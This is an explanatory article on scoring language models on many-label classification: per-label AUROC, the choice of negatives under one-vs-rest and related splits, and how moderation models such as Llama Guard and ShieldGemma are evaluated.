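# Evaluating language models on many-label classification with one-vs-rest sub-tasks and per-label AUROC

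## What do multi-class, multi-label and AUROC mean?

Classification means assigning examples to categories, such as labeling an email as spam or not spam, a chest X-ray with one or more findings, or a chat message with a type of harm. Many benchmarks for language models have a long list of categories. One common way to score a model on them is to ask a yes/no question for each category, measure how well the model separates the yes cases from the no cases, and average the results. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC (many papers write AUC or ROC AUC). Radar engineers developed the curve during the Second World War to detect enemy objects, and psychologists and medical researchers later adopted it.

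In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model for content moderation that checks whether a chat message breaks a safety policy. The paper *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) sets out a policy with six harm categories, and Meta's red team (staff who probe models for bad behaviour) sorted 13,997 prompts according to that policy.

| Class | Prompts | Share of all prompts |
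|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 12.5% |
| Sexual content | 283 | 2.0% |
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 28.0% |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 1.2% |
| Regulated or controlled substances | 566 | 4.0% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 0.6% |
| Safe | 7,228 | 51.6% |

There is still no standard list of harms. Llama Guard's successor, Llama Guard 3, has 14 hazard categories and Google's ShieldGemma has four, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a paper on a newer moderation model. The arithmetic below works the same way with any list.

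### Binary, multi-class and multi-label tasks

Asking a model whether one of these messages is safe or unsafe is a binary task, because there are two possible answers. Asking which one of the seven classes the message belongs to is a multi-class task, in which each example has exactly one correct class out of three or more. Asking which of the six harms it contains, if any, is a multi-label task, in which an example may have none, one or several correct labels. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions with medical examples: whether a patient has a condition, how severe it is on a graded scale, and which diagnoses belong on the patient's problem list.

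The multi-label task has many more possible answers than the multi-class task, which has seven here. A multi-label model chooses a subset of the labels, and *m* labels have 2^*m* subsets (Kumar, 2026, *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*), so six harms allow 64 answers.

It can be unclear whether a benchmark is multi-class or multi-label. The red team's class counts add up to exactly 13,997, the total number of prompts, so the labellers put each prompt in a single class. The policy helps with this by counting a message as criminal planning only if it fits none of the other harms. But Llama Guard's output format is multi-label. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if the message is unsafe, lists every category it violates on the next. A prompt about buying a gun to rob a pharmacy could reasonably get two categories from the model and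 only one from the labellers.

The standard example of a multi-label dataset is the one that Jigsaw, a Google unit, released for a 2018 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. It consists of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, annotated with six possible labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. *Neo* (2021), a paper on a tool for displaying classification errors, gives the example of a comment that is both mildly toxic and a threat. Most comments have no label, and the sample Kumar tested averaged 0.2 labels per comment. Evaluators can also combine the six labels. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) treats a Jigsaw comment as positive if it has any of them, which makes the dataset one binary task.

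### Counting errors at a threshold

One sub-task on the Llama Guard data is to decide only whether a message belongs to the category of regulated or controlled substances. It has 566 positives (messages that do) and 13,431 negatives (messages that don't). The share of positives, here 4.0%, is called the prevalence.

Suppose a model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the message is more likely to be about drugs, and the platform flags every message scoring above 0.5. That cut-off is the threshold. Suppose the model flags 600 messages, including 450 of the 566 that really are about drugs. The 566 is a real count, but the model's results are invented for this example. The model has then made 450 correct flags and 150 false alarms, missed 116 drug messages, and correctly left 13,281 messages alone. The standard metrics are all calculated from these four counts.

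- The true positive rate is the share of positives that the model catches: 450 of 566, or 0.80. "Recall" and "sensitivity" are other names for it.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the model flags by mistake: 150 of 13,431, or 0.011. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus this number.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserved it: 450 of 600, or 0.75.
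- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. Here it is 0.77.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the model gets right, would be 98%, but a model that never flags anything would get 96%. McKinney and colleagues likewise warn that if 5% of medical notes document a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate and misses every case.

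Each of these numbers applies to only one threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the same model, with the same scores, might flag 1,000 messages, 520 of them correctly. Recall rises to 0.92, precision drops to 0.52 and F1 falls to 0.66. F1 therefore depends on both how good the model's scores are and how well the threshold was chosen. *CLSGen* (2026), a paper on training a language model to classify and explain its answer at once, deals with this by reporting F1 twice, at the default threshold of 0.5 and at the threshold that worked best on separate development data.

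### From the ROC curve to AUROC

The ROC curve uses every threshold, so there is no need to choose one. In an example with five messages, two are positives, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three are negatives, with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The threshold starts above all the scores, so the model flags nothing, and then moves down past one message at a time.

| Threshold | Scores above it | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
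|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | undefined |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.9, 0.7 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.1 | all five | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Here it is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. It rises by 1/2 each time the threshold passes a positive and moves right by 1/3 each time it passes a negative. The curve is at height 1/2 for the first third of the horizontal axis, which gives an area of 1/6, and at height 1 for the remaining two thirds, which gives 4/6. The AUROC is the total area under the curve, which is 5/6, or about 0.83.

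There is a second way to get the same number, and it is the more useful one to remember. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (positives × negatives)

The five messages make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 0.9 scores above all three negatives. The positive at 0.6 scores above the negatives at 0.4 and 0.2 but below the one at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is again 0.83. If the negative at 0.7 had scored 0.6 instead, that pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be 5.5/6, or 0.92. The two methods agree because the steps of the staircase divide the plot into six equal boxes, one for each pair. A box lies under the curve exactly when its positive scores higher than its negative.

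With thousands of examples nobody lists the pairs. Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, recommend a shortcut based on ranks. Put all the scores in increasing order and number them: 0.2 is 1, 0.4 is 2, 0.6 is 3, 0.7 is 4 and 0.9 is 5. The positives have ranks 3 and 5. The lower positive has rank 3 because two negatives and the message itself sit at or below it; the higher one has rank 5 because three negatives and both positives do. Take away the positives from each rank and what remains is the number of negatives each one beats, 2 and 3, which again makes 5 out of 6. In general, with *S* for the sum of the positives' ranks, *P* for the number of positives and *N* for the number of negatives, and no ties:

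AUROC = (*S* − *P*(*P* + 1)/2) ÷ (*P* × *N*)

This is the statistic of the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, which tests whether two samples differ. Hand and Till prefer it to measuring the area under a smoothed version of the curve, because drawing the curve from several points at a time typically underestimates the area.

An AUROC of 1.0 means every positive outscores every negative, so some threshold separates them perfectly. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a model that gives every message the same score gets exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. A value well below 0.5 means the ranking is informative but reversed, and swapping yes and no would fix it. A related metric, AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall, drawn from the same thresholds. Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC over AUROC for Llama Guard because they wanted a metric that focuses on the unsafe messages.

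### Why evaluators like it

An obvious advantage of AUROC is that nobody has to pick a threshold. This can matter a lot, as Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) show in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*. They asked MedGemma-27B, a model adapted for medicine, yes/no questions about chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its score. On the question of whether an X-ray was normal, the model had an AUROC of 0.921. At the default threshold of 0.5, though, it answered "no" for every X-ray, so a metric tied to that threshold would have made it look useless even though its ranking was good. With a threshold of 0.005, chosen on separate validation data, it found 94.5% of the normal X-rays, with a specificity of 0.696. For the question about support devices, the best threshold was 0.899.

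AUROC also lets an evaluator avoid deciding how bad each kind of error is. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for flagging a message is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. Someone who thinks that missing a self-harm message is nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag everything above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Hand and Till note that these relative harms are typically difficult to determine. AUROC doesn't need them because it only compares the scores of the positives with those of the negatives, regardless of how rare the positives are.

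AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score between 0 and 1 leaves it unchanged. This seems to have helped in the Jigsaw contest, which began with log loss, a metric that depends on the exact probabilities. A competitor's write-up, *Kaggle* (2018), describes teams spending their effort on "silly post-processing" of their numbers until the organisers switched to AUROC, and praises the change. The organisers, however, attributed the switch to changes in the dataset in a notice of 30 January 2018, reproduced in the code repository *toxic comments classification*.

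David Hand, of Hand and Till, argued in 2009 that AUROC does contain assumptions about costs. Read as a measure of classification performance, it amounts to an average loss over many possible costs, and the weight on each cost depends on the model's own scores. Two models are therefore judged under different assumptions about costs, which Hand likened to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem arises only if one assumes that users always choose the best threshold. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly drawn example, which is positive half the time, and every balance between the costs of misses and false alarms is equally likely, then the expected loss is (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4 for any model, so a higher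 AUROC always means a lower loss.

The reply works, but it assumes a user who sets thresholds more or less blindly. Under that assumption, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4. For a platform with one known threshold, precision and recall at that threshold are more relevant, and McKinney and colleagues advise giving them precedence whenever users will see only a yes or a no. The dispute doesn't affect the interpretation of AUROC as the chance of ranking a pair correctly. Flach and colleagues call that interpretation coherent and say that Hand was not criticizing it.

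### Beyond two classes

AUROC requires each example to be a positive or a negative, but the Llama Guard data has seven classes. A message about drugs should score higher than a message about guns if the score is for drugs, and lower if it is for guns, so there is no single ranking to check. In multi-label data, one comment can also be a positive for both threats and insults.

Evaluators get around this by splitting the benchmark into yes/no sub-tasks, one per label. They obtain a score from the model for every example on every label, compute an AUROC for each label, and average the AUROCs. In the Jigsaw contest, for example, competitors submitted six probabilities per comment, and their result was the mean of the six AUROCs.

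Per-label AUROC needs a score for each label, and some models don't provide one. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation models, describes OpenAI's Omni-Moderation as returning a continuous score for each category. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns only three yes/no outputs (harmful request, harmful response, refusal) and names no category, so there is nothing to rank the drug messages by.

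AUROC can be averaged across labels in several ways. Jigsaw uses a plain mean, or macro average, so the threat label, with 689 comments in the dataset, counts as much as the toxic label, with 21,384. A weighted average would count each label in proportion to its number of positive examples, and a micro average would pool all the comment-label pairs and compute one AUROC from them.

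## How is a benchmark with many labels split into yes/no tasks, and which examples become the negatives?

The split starts from a table with one row per example and one column per label. A cell holds 1 if the label applies to the example and 0 if it doesn't. The table below has six invented messages as rows and three kinds of harm as columns.

| | Message | Drugs | Guns | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
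| 1 | Where can I buy cocaine? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | How do I get a pistol without a licence? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Who will trade me a pistol for some cocaine? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Write a threat I can send to my neighbour. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | How long does aspirin take to work? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | What is the capital of Peru? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column is one sub-task. For the drugs label, the evaluator compares the model's drugs score for each of the six messages with the drugs column. Messages 1 and 3 are the positives and the other four are the negatives, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 positive-negative pairs to compare. The guns sub-task reuses the same six messages, with messages 2 and 3 as the positives. Message 3 is therefore a positive in two sub-tasks, while messages 5 and 6 are negatives in all three.

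A multi-class benchmark gives the same kind of table, except that every row has exactly one 1. The tutorial *Multiclass Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC)*, from the Python library scikit-learn, builds one for three species of iris. The test set has 75 flowers, so the labels become a table of 75 rows and 3 columns, and a virginica flower gets the row 0, 0, 1. The classifier produces a second table of the same shape containing its scores, which are 0.38, 0.05 and 0.57 for the first flower. The AUROC for virginica comes from comparing the last columns of the two tables.

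### Three ways to choose the negatives

The positives of a sub-task are the examples that have its label. The evaluator has to choose the negatives, and there are three common ways to do it.

One-vs-rest, which some papers call one-vs-all, uses every example that lacks the label as a negative. In the drugs sub-task above, the negatives are the pistol request, the threat and the two harmless questions. One-vs-benign uses only the two harmless questions as negatives and leaves out the pistol request and the threat. One-vs-one uses two classes, such as drugs and guns, and leaves out everything else.

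The choice makes a big difference to the size of a sub-task. This is what happens to the 566 prompts about controlled substances in Llama Guard's dataset:

| Scheme | Positives | Negatives | Prompts left out | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-rest | 566 | 13,431 | 0 | 4.0% |
| One-vs-benign | 566 | 7,228 | 6,203 | 7.3% |
| One-vs-one, against guns | 566 | 166 | 13,265 | 77.3% |

One-vs-rest gives one sub-task per class, so seven for this dataset. One-vs-one gives one per pair of classes, which is 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21. Hand and Till's multi-class version of AUROC averages over all such pairs. One-vs-one assumes that each example belongs to a single class. In a multi-label benchmark, the request to trade a pistol for cocaine would belong to both the drugs and guns classes, so the evaluator would have to leave it out of the comparison between them.

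### Splitting the test and training the classifier

"One-vs-rest" also refers to a way of training a multi-class classifier, in which you fit one yes/no classifier per class and pick the class whose classifier gives the highest score. The scikit-learn tutorial warns readers not to confuse this with one-vs-rest evaluation, which works for any classifier, regardless of how it was trained. The tutorial's own classifier is a single logistic regression for all three species. Its explanation of one-vs-one is a bit confusing because it describes fitting one classifier per pair of classes, while the code reuses the scores from the single logistic regression and computes an AUROC on two species at a time.

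For a language model, the evaluator can therefore usually choose the scheme after scoring. Once there is a saved score for every example and every label, switching from one-vs-rest to one-vs-benign only requires deleting some rows. But when researchers fit a new classifier for each sub-task, as in the probing benchmarks below, the negatives affect what the classifier learns as well as how hard its test is.

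### How the mix of negatives determines the AUROC

AUROC compares random positives with random negatives, and drawing a random negative amounts to drawing a group of negatives first (benign messages, say, or messages about guns), with a chance equal to its share of the negatives, and then drawing an example from that group. The one-vs-rest AUROC is therefore the average of the AUROCs against each group, weighted by group size:

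AUROC(one-vs-rest) = (*N*₁ ÷ *N*) × AUROC₁ + (*N*₂ ÷ *N*) × AUROC₂ + …

*N* is the total number of negatives, *N*₁ is the number in the first group, and AUROC₁ is the AUROC of the positives against that group alone. The formula is exact, even when scores are tied. Each negative is in exactly one group, so the counts of correctly ranked pairs in each group add up to the overall count.

Suppose a model's drugs score has an AUROC of 0.95 against benign messages and 0.70 against messages from a similar harm category. If 90% of the negatives are benign and the other 10% come from the similar category, the one-vs-rest AUROC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925. If the split is half and half, it is 0.825. The one-vs-benign AUROC is 0.95 in both cases. Only the mix of negatives changed, so one-vs-rest AUROCs from two benchmarks aren't comparable unless their negatives have a similar mix. An evaluator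 can also raise the one-vs-rest AUROC by adding easy negatives.

Confusing a label with a rare negative label barely lowers its one-vs-rest AUROC. In Llama Guard's dataset, controlled substances has 13,431 negatives, of which 53.8% are safe, 29.1% are criminal planning, 13.0% are violence and hate, and only 1.2% are about guns. If a model separates drug messages perfectly from all the other negatives but can't tell them from gun messages, its AUROC against the gun messages is 0.5, but its one-vs-rest AUROC is 0.994. That score therefore can't be relied on to show that a model can tell drugs from guns. If the model has the same problem with criminal planning instead, its one-vs-rest AUROC is 0.854.

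Comments in Kumar's sample of the Jigsaw data had 0.2 labels on average, so at most a fifth of them had any label. In a one-vs-rest task on data like that, the negatives are mostly harmless comments, so the AUROC will be close to the one-vs-benign figure regardless of how the model scores other kinds of abuse.

If a paper gives the one-vs-rest AUROC, the AUROC against benign messages, and the group sizes, the reader can calculate the AUROC against the other harms. In the example, it is (0.925 − 0.9 × 0.95) ÷ 0.1 = 0.70. When benign messages are 90% of the negatives, though, a rounding error of 0.005 in the one-vs-rest figure becomes an error of 0.05 in the result.

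The iris results in the scikit-learn tutorial are a rough check on the formula. The tutorial reports an AUROC of 0.77 for virginica against the rest, 0.90 for virginica and setosa, and 0.64 for virginica and versicolor. The three species are equally common in the test set, so the formula gives the plain average of 0.90 and 0.64, which is 0.77. The match could have been less close, because the formula uses the virginica scores for both pairs, while each of the tutorial's pair figures averages one AUROC from the virginica scores and one from the other species' scores.

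Benign examples also vary in how closely they resemble harmful ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports results for Google's ShieldGemma on harmful prompts from several sources. Its AUROC was 0.99 against harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, but between 0.76 and 0.86 against XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. WildGuard had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every combination of harmful and harmless sources. The choice of benign examples can therefore determine whether a benchmark shows much difference between the two models.

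### Probing benchmarks and resampling

Researchers who study how language models work internally use the same kind of split. They train probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activations, to find out whether the model represents a concept. In recent years, many have also studied whether sparse autoencoders help. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise.

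*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) builds 35 one-vs-rest tasks from five datasets: biographies by profession, Amazon reviews by product and sentiment, parliamentary text by language, GitHub code by programming language, and news by topic. Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. For each task, it selects the one, two or five features whose average activation differs most between the positives and the negatives, and trains a logistic regression on those features alone.

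The benchmark draws negatives from subsets of at most five classes rather than from the whole dataset, sometimes making several subsets from one dataset. This keeps the share of positives at 20% or more. Each profession is therefore compared with at most four others, and how easy it is to recognise depends partly on which ones. A feature for hospitals might be enough to separate nurses from lawyers and painters, but not from surgeons.

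*SAEBench* measures accuracy, not AUROC, so the share of positives strongly affects its scores. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.65 for a baseline that uses the model's raw activations. If only 20% of examples were positive, always answering "no" would score 0.80, so the tasks are probably closer to balanced than the 20% minimum suggests.

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no datasets. Many of these test for different labels from the same multi-class source, including three New York boroughs, three US states, three types of cancer, six occupations from Wikidata, and all three answers from MNLI, which tests whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The main result for each method is its mean test AUROC across the datasets. Each dataset has equal weight, so a source split into six occupations counts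 six times.

In their standard setup the classes are balanced, with up to 1,024 training examples per dataset and at least 100 test examples (1,945 on average). In a separate experiment they vary the share of positives in 19 steps from 5% to 95%, using the same share in the training and test sets. To test whether sparse autoencoders help, they choose the best method for each dataset on validation data, once with autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. In the balanced setup they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The probes did not meaningfully improve results at any of the 19 class ratios either.

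If the evaluator rebalances a test set by removing negatives at random, each group of negatives keeps roughly its share, so the AUROC stays the same on average. Precision goes up, though, because there are fewer negatives to flag by mistake. Drawing equal numbers from every other class can change the AUROC, because it changes the weights in the mixture formula. Suppose the drugs score, which has an AUROC of 0.95 against benign messages, has 0.70 against each of the five other harm categories. If the evaluator draws equally from those six classes, benign messages are only a sixth of the negatives, and the AUROC is 0.74.

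Evaluators can also rebalance a task by adding examples. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) do this in *Iris Content Guard*, a paper on a moderation model from the AI company Reflection. They copy randomly chosen examples from the smaller class until there are as many safe items as harmful ones. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, this raises their model's F1 for user requests from 0.873 to 0.936. AUROC would, on average, have stayed the same.

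### Llama Guard's three schemes

In 2023, Inan and colleagues used three schemes to compare Llama Guard with commercial moderation services that had different lists of harms.

The first scheme gives each message a single safe/unsafe score, which is the highest of its category scores. If a service returns 0.1 for hate, 0.7 for violence and 0.2 for self-harm, the message gets 0.7. The category doesn't have to be right, so a high violence score on a message about drugs still counts in the service's favour. On this measure, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 on the prompts in its own test set.

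The Llama Guard paper used one-vs-rest to compute per-category scores for its own model. Llama Guard is a language model that reads its policy from the prompt, so the policy could list only the category being tested and instruct the model to answer "unsafe" for that category alone. Prompts from all the other harm categories were negatives.

Inan and colleagues scored the commercial services one-vs-benign, using only harmless messages as negatives. OpenAI's moderation service and Jigsaw's Perspective have fixed categories, and neither has one for drugs or weapons, so it isn't obvious which of their scores to use for those labels. With only harmless negatives, a score for harm in general can be enough. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that this method can remove the hard negatives and produce optimistic results.

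These are the results for prompts. They are AUPRCs, not AUROCs.

| Category | Llama Guard (one-vs-rest) | OpenAI (one-vs-benign) | Perspective (one-vs-benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.857 | 0.666 | 0.578 |
| Sexual content | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.243 |
| Criminal planning | 0.927 | 0.596 | 0.534 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.798 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| Controlled substances | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.110 |
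| Self-harm | 0.842 | 0.417 | 0.107 |

The scheme favours the two services, yet Llama Guard scores higher in every row, which makes its lead more convincing. If one of the services had scored higher in some category, it would have been hard to say why. Llama Guard had a different advantage because it was trained on prompts from the same collection, with labels from the same policy. OpenAI's 0.035 for guns is barely better than the result for random scores, which would be about 0.022, the share of positives in that sub-task.

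The mixture formula doesn't work for these numbers, because precision depends on how many negatives there are as well as which ones. Converting the table into AUROCs would require the scores themselves.

Inan and colleagues also ran Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where its per-category results were lower than its overall result. They attribute this to one-vs-rest penalising the model for choosing the wrong category even when it correctly recognises a message as unsafe. Llama Guard's policy does not distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, which OpenAI's dataset treats as separate categories. In cases like this, a low one-vs-rest score can reflect a difference in how the two policies divide harms into categories.

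### What later guard models do

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) followed Llama Guard's approach fairly closely. Its overall score is the maximum over the harm types, and its scores per harm type are one-vs-rest. The test set has 4,500 examples, including 895 of hate speech and 239 of harassment, so hate speech can make up as much as 21% of the negatives in the harassment sub-task. GPT-4, one of the baselines, classified 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment, which lowers its harassment score under one-vs-rest but wouldn't have affected it under one-vs-benign.

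The same problem arises in image moderation. *SafeVision* (2025) reports a one-vs-rest AUPRC for each category and warns that a category's false positive rate is not the false positive rate on safe images. If the model flags a violent image as hateful, that is a false positive in the hate sub-task, even though blocking the image was the right decision.

The results per category in *Iris Content Guard* are closer to one-vs-benign. The model gives each message 14 scores, one per harm category, and the highest is the overall score. Ovalle and colleagues set the threshold so that the model flags at most 5% of safe items, then count the harmful items it catches in each category in two ways. The first count includes an item if any of the 14 scores is above the threshold, and the second includes it only if the score for its own category is. The model catches 78.6% of harmful requests by the first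 count and 75.3% by the second. The gap is larger for sexual content (86.5% against 74.0%) and illegal activities (76.4% against 66.4%), which overlap with categories such as sex crimes and fraud.

The stricter count is a good test of whether the correct label's score rises, but it doesn't test whether the other labels' scores stay low. If the fraud score were high for every harmful request, the result for fraud would still be excellent, because the only negatives that affect the threshold are safe items. A one-vs-rest AUROC for the fraud score would reveal the problem.

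Some evaluations have no negatives in the individual categories. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of moderation systems, reports the share of harmful items that each system detects, with 100 items per category. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation detects 90% of the cyber items and 46% of the privacy items. These detection rates help find gaps in a system's coverage, but they need a false positive rate alongside them, because a system that flagged everything would get 100% in every category.

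Evaluators also have to choose how to apply a per-category model to a benchmark that has only safe and unsafe labels. In *PAM* (2025), ShieldGemma flags a response if any of its four categories does, with thresholds of 0.14 for the small version and 0.17 for the larger one, chosen to maximise F1 on training data. *Granite Guardian* (2024) gives ShieldGemma only its "dangerous content" policy for every benchmark, including those that contain other kinds of harm. The two papers test ShieldGemma on different tasks, so their results for it aren't interchangeable.

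*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains and tests its model only on safe versus unsafe, so it doesn't need to choose negatives for each of the 13 harm categories in its data. Three language models assigned the categories, and an example stayed in the dataset only if at least two of them chose the same one. A prompt that all three judged harmful was still dropped if each picked a different category. This filter removed 4.8% of the prompts generated for finance, medicine and law. It makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes examples on the border between two harms, which would be difficult negatives in a one-vs-rest split.

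### Classes that exclude each other

In a multi-class benchmark, a higher score for one class should come at the expense of the others. The split throws this away, because each AUROC compares scores within a column and never across a row. Here is an invented model with three messages and three classes:

| True class | Drugs score | Guns score | Safe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
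| Guns | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Safe | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In every column, the message that belongs to the class has the highest score, so all three AUROCs are 1.0. But in every row, the highest score is for guns, so a system that picked the top class would label all three messages as guns and get only one right. The two errors would show up in an evaluation that asks for a single category and measures accuracy, as *ProGuard* (2025) does for recognizing harm categories.

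Seven one-vs-rest AUROCs from one multi-class benchmark also aren't seven independent tests, since they come from the same examples. With two classes and scores that add up to 1, the two AUROCs are always identical, because the second sub-task swaps the positives and negatives and subtracts every score from 1. With more classes the AUROCs differ, but a drug message with a low drugs score and a high guns score can lower both the drugs AUROC and the guns AUROC.

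### Labels that nobody annotated

The split treats every 0 in the label table as a confirmed negative, but in many benchmarks a 0 only means that no annotator applied that label. Where each message got a single class, as in Llama Guard's data, a request to trade a pistol for cocaine might be labeled as drugs and so have a 0 for guns. The evaluation would then count a high guns score as an error, even though the score is right.

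*Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that missing labels can turn many positives into negatives. Ten annotators marked every category that applied, out of 15, for 15,063 test and validation examples from existing toxicity datasets. Majority votes produced 24,034 positive labels, or about 1.6 per example. If each example had kept only its most obvious label, at least 8,971 labels (37%) would have been missing, and each missing label would have made a positive example a negative in that label's sub-task. In one case, a message about running a ring that trades in sexual material involving children was labeled only "illegal activity", so a model that also flags it as child exploitation gets a false positive.

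Unannotated positives lower the AUROC, and the mixture formula gives the size of the drop when they are treated as one group of negatives. If the model scores them about the same as the annotated positives, the AUROC against that group is about 0.5. When they are 10% of the negatives, a perfect model gets 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

Missing labels usually do much less damage to AUROC when the label is rare. Suppose that 100 of the 13,831 negatives for guns in Llama Guard's data were also about guns. A perfect model would still have an AUROC of 0.996. Precision would fall much further, to 0.62, for a model that flagged exactly the 166 annotated messages and those 100. Missing labels can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model that scored the 166 annotated messages above all others, including the 100 unlabelled gun messages, would have an AUROC of 1.0 and beat the model that found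 all the gun messages.

One-vs-benign avoids most of this because it excludes every example labelled with another harm, including the mislabelled ones. But it also excludes the hard negatives. When a model does much better one-vs-benign than one-vs-rest, it may be confusing two kinds of harm, or the annotators may have missed labels, and the two AUROCs alone can't show which. GPT-4's tendency to classify hate speech as harassment could be partly confusion and partly missed labels. *ShieldGemma* defines harassment as abuse that targets another individual, which plenty of hate speech does, and 141 of its test examples have more than one harm label.

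Reading the highest-scoring negatives is a quick way to check for wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues did something similar with CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They looked at sentences that their probes classified as ungrammatical but the dataset labeled grammatical, and most were ungrammatical. They then had three language models label 1,000 random sentences, and the majority label differed from the dataset's for 25% of them. Some of that disagreement surely comes from the language models' mistakes, but it is a lot for an established benchmark.

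Ovalle and colleagues use a more systematic solution in training. A safe message is a negative for all 14 categories. A harmful message is a negative for at most one category, which must be one that rarely occurs together with the message's own labels. Training ignores the harmful message's other blank cells, because treating them as 0 would penalise the model for predicting categories that often occur together, such as fraud and illegal activities. They also cap the number of these extra negatives in each category at its number of positives, so that a rare category doesn't get low scores on every message.

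An evaluator could apply the same rule to a test set, using only safe messages and messages from clearly unrelated categories as negatives. This would be harder than one-vs-benign, and missing labels would affect it less than one-vs-rest. It still wouldn't measure whether a model can tell closely related harms apart. Measuring that requires annotators to check every label on every example.

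## How is a language model made to give a score for each label?

Besides the label table, the sub-tasks need a score from the model for every cell, and language models don't produce scores by default. A model asked whether a message is about drugs writes "yes" or "no". These answers sort the messages into two groups, but AUROC also needs an order within each group.

The numbers do exist inside the model. It writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

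P(token) = exp(logit of the token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

For a message about cocaine, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.62 and "no" 0.31, which leaves 0.07 for everything else. An evaluator who can read these probabilities needs one query per score. Otherwise, the evaluator has to get the score from the text the model writes, which takes more work or gives a coarser result.

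### "Yes" against "no" at the first token

The usual score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

In the example, the score is 0.62 ÷ 0.93, or 0.67. Subtracting the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes" gives a different score but ranks the examples in the same order, so the AUROC is the same.

*FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of this to test six multimodal language models on photographs of the retina. The benchmark has ten datasets and three yes/no questions: whether the eye has any diabetic retinopathy, whether it has retinopathy serious enough for a referral, and whether it shows signs of glaucoma. Each prompt ends by telling the model to respond only with "yes" or "no".

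A model can answer with "yes", "Yes" or "yes" with a space in front, which are all different tokens. Restrepo and colleagues collect the variants with no prefix, a leading space or a leading line break, keep those that are a single token, and use the highest probability among them as the score. They don't divide it by the sum of the "yes" and "no" probabilities.

Both choices can change the ranking. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45, "no" 0.05 and a line break 0.50 for one photograph, and "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.40 for a second. The raw probability of "yes" ranks the second photograph first. Dividing it by the sum of the "yes" and "no" probabilities gives 0.90 and 0.60, which ranks the first photograph first and seems to better reflect what the model would answer. Taking the maximum over spellings causes a similar problem when the model splits its probability between two spellings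 of "yes". Adding the spellings' probabilities would give the probability of "yes" in any spelling.

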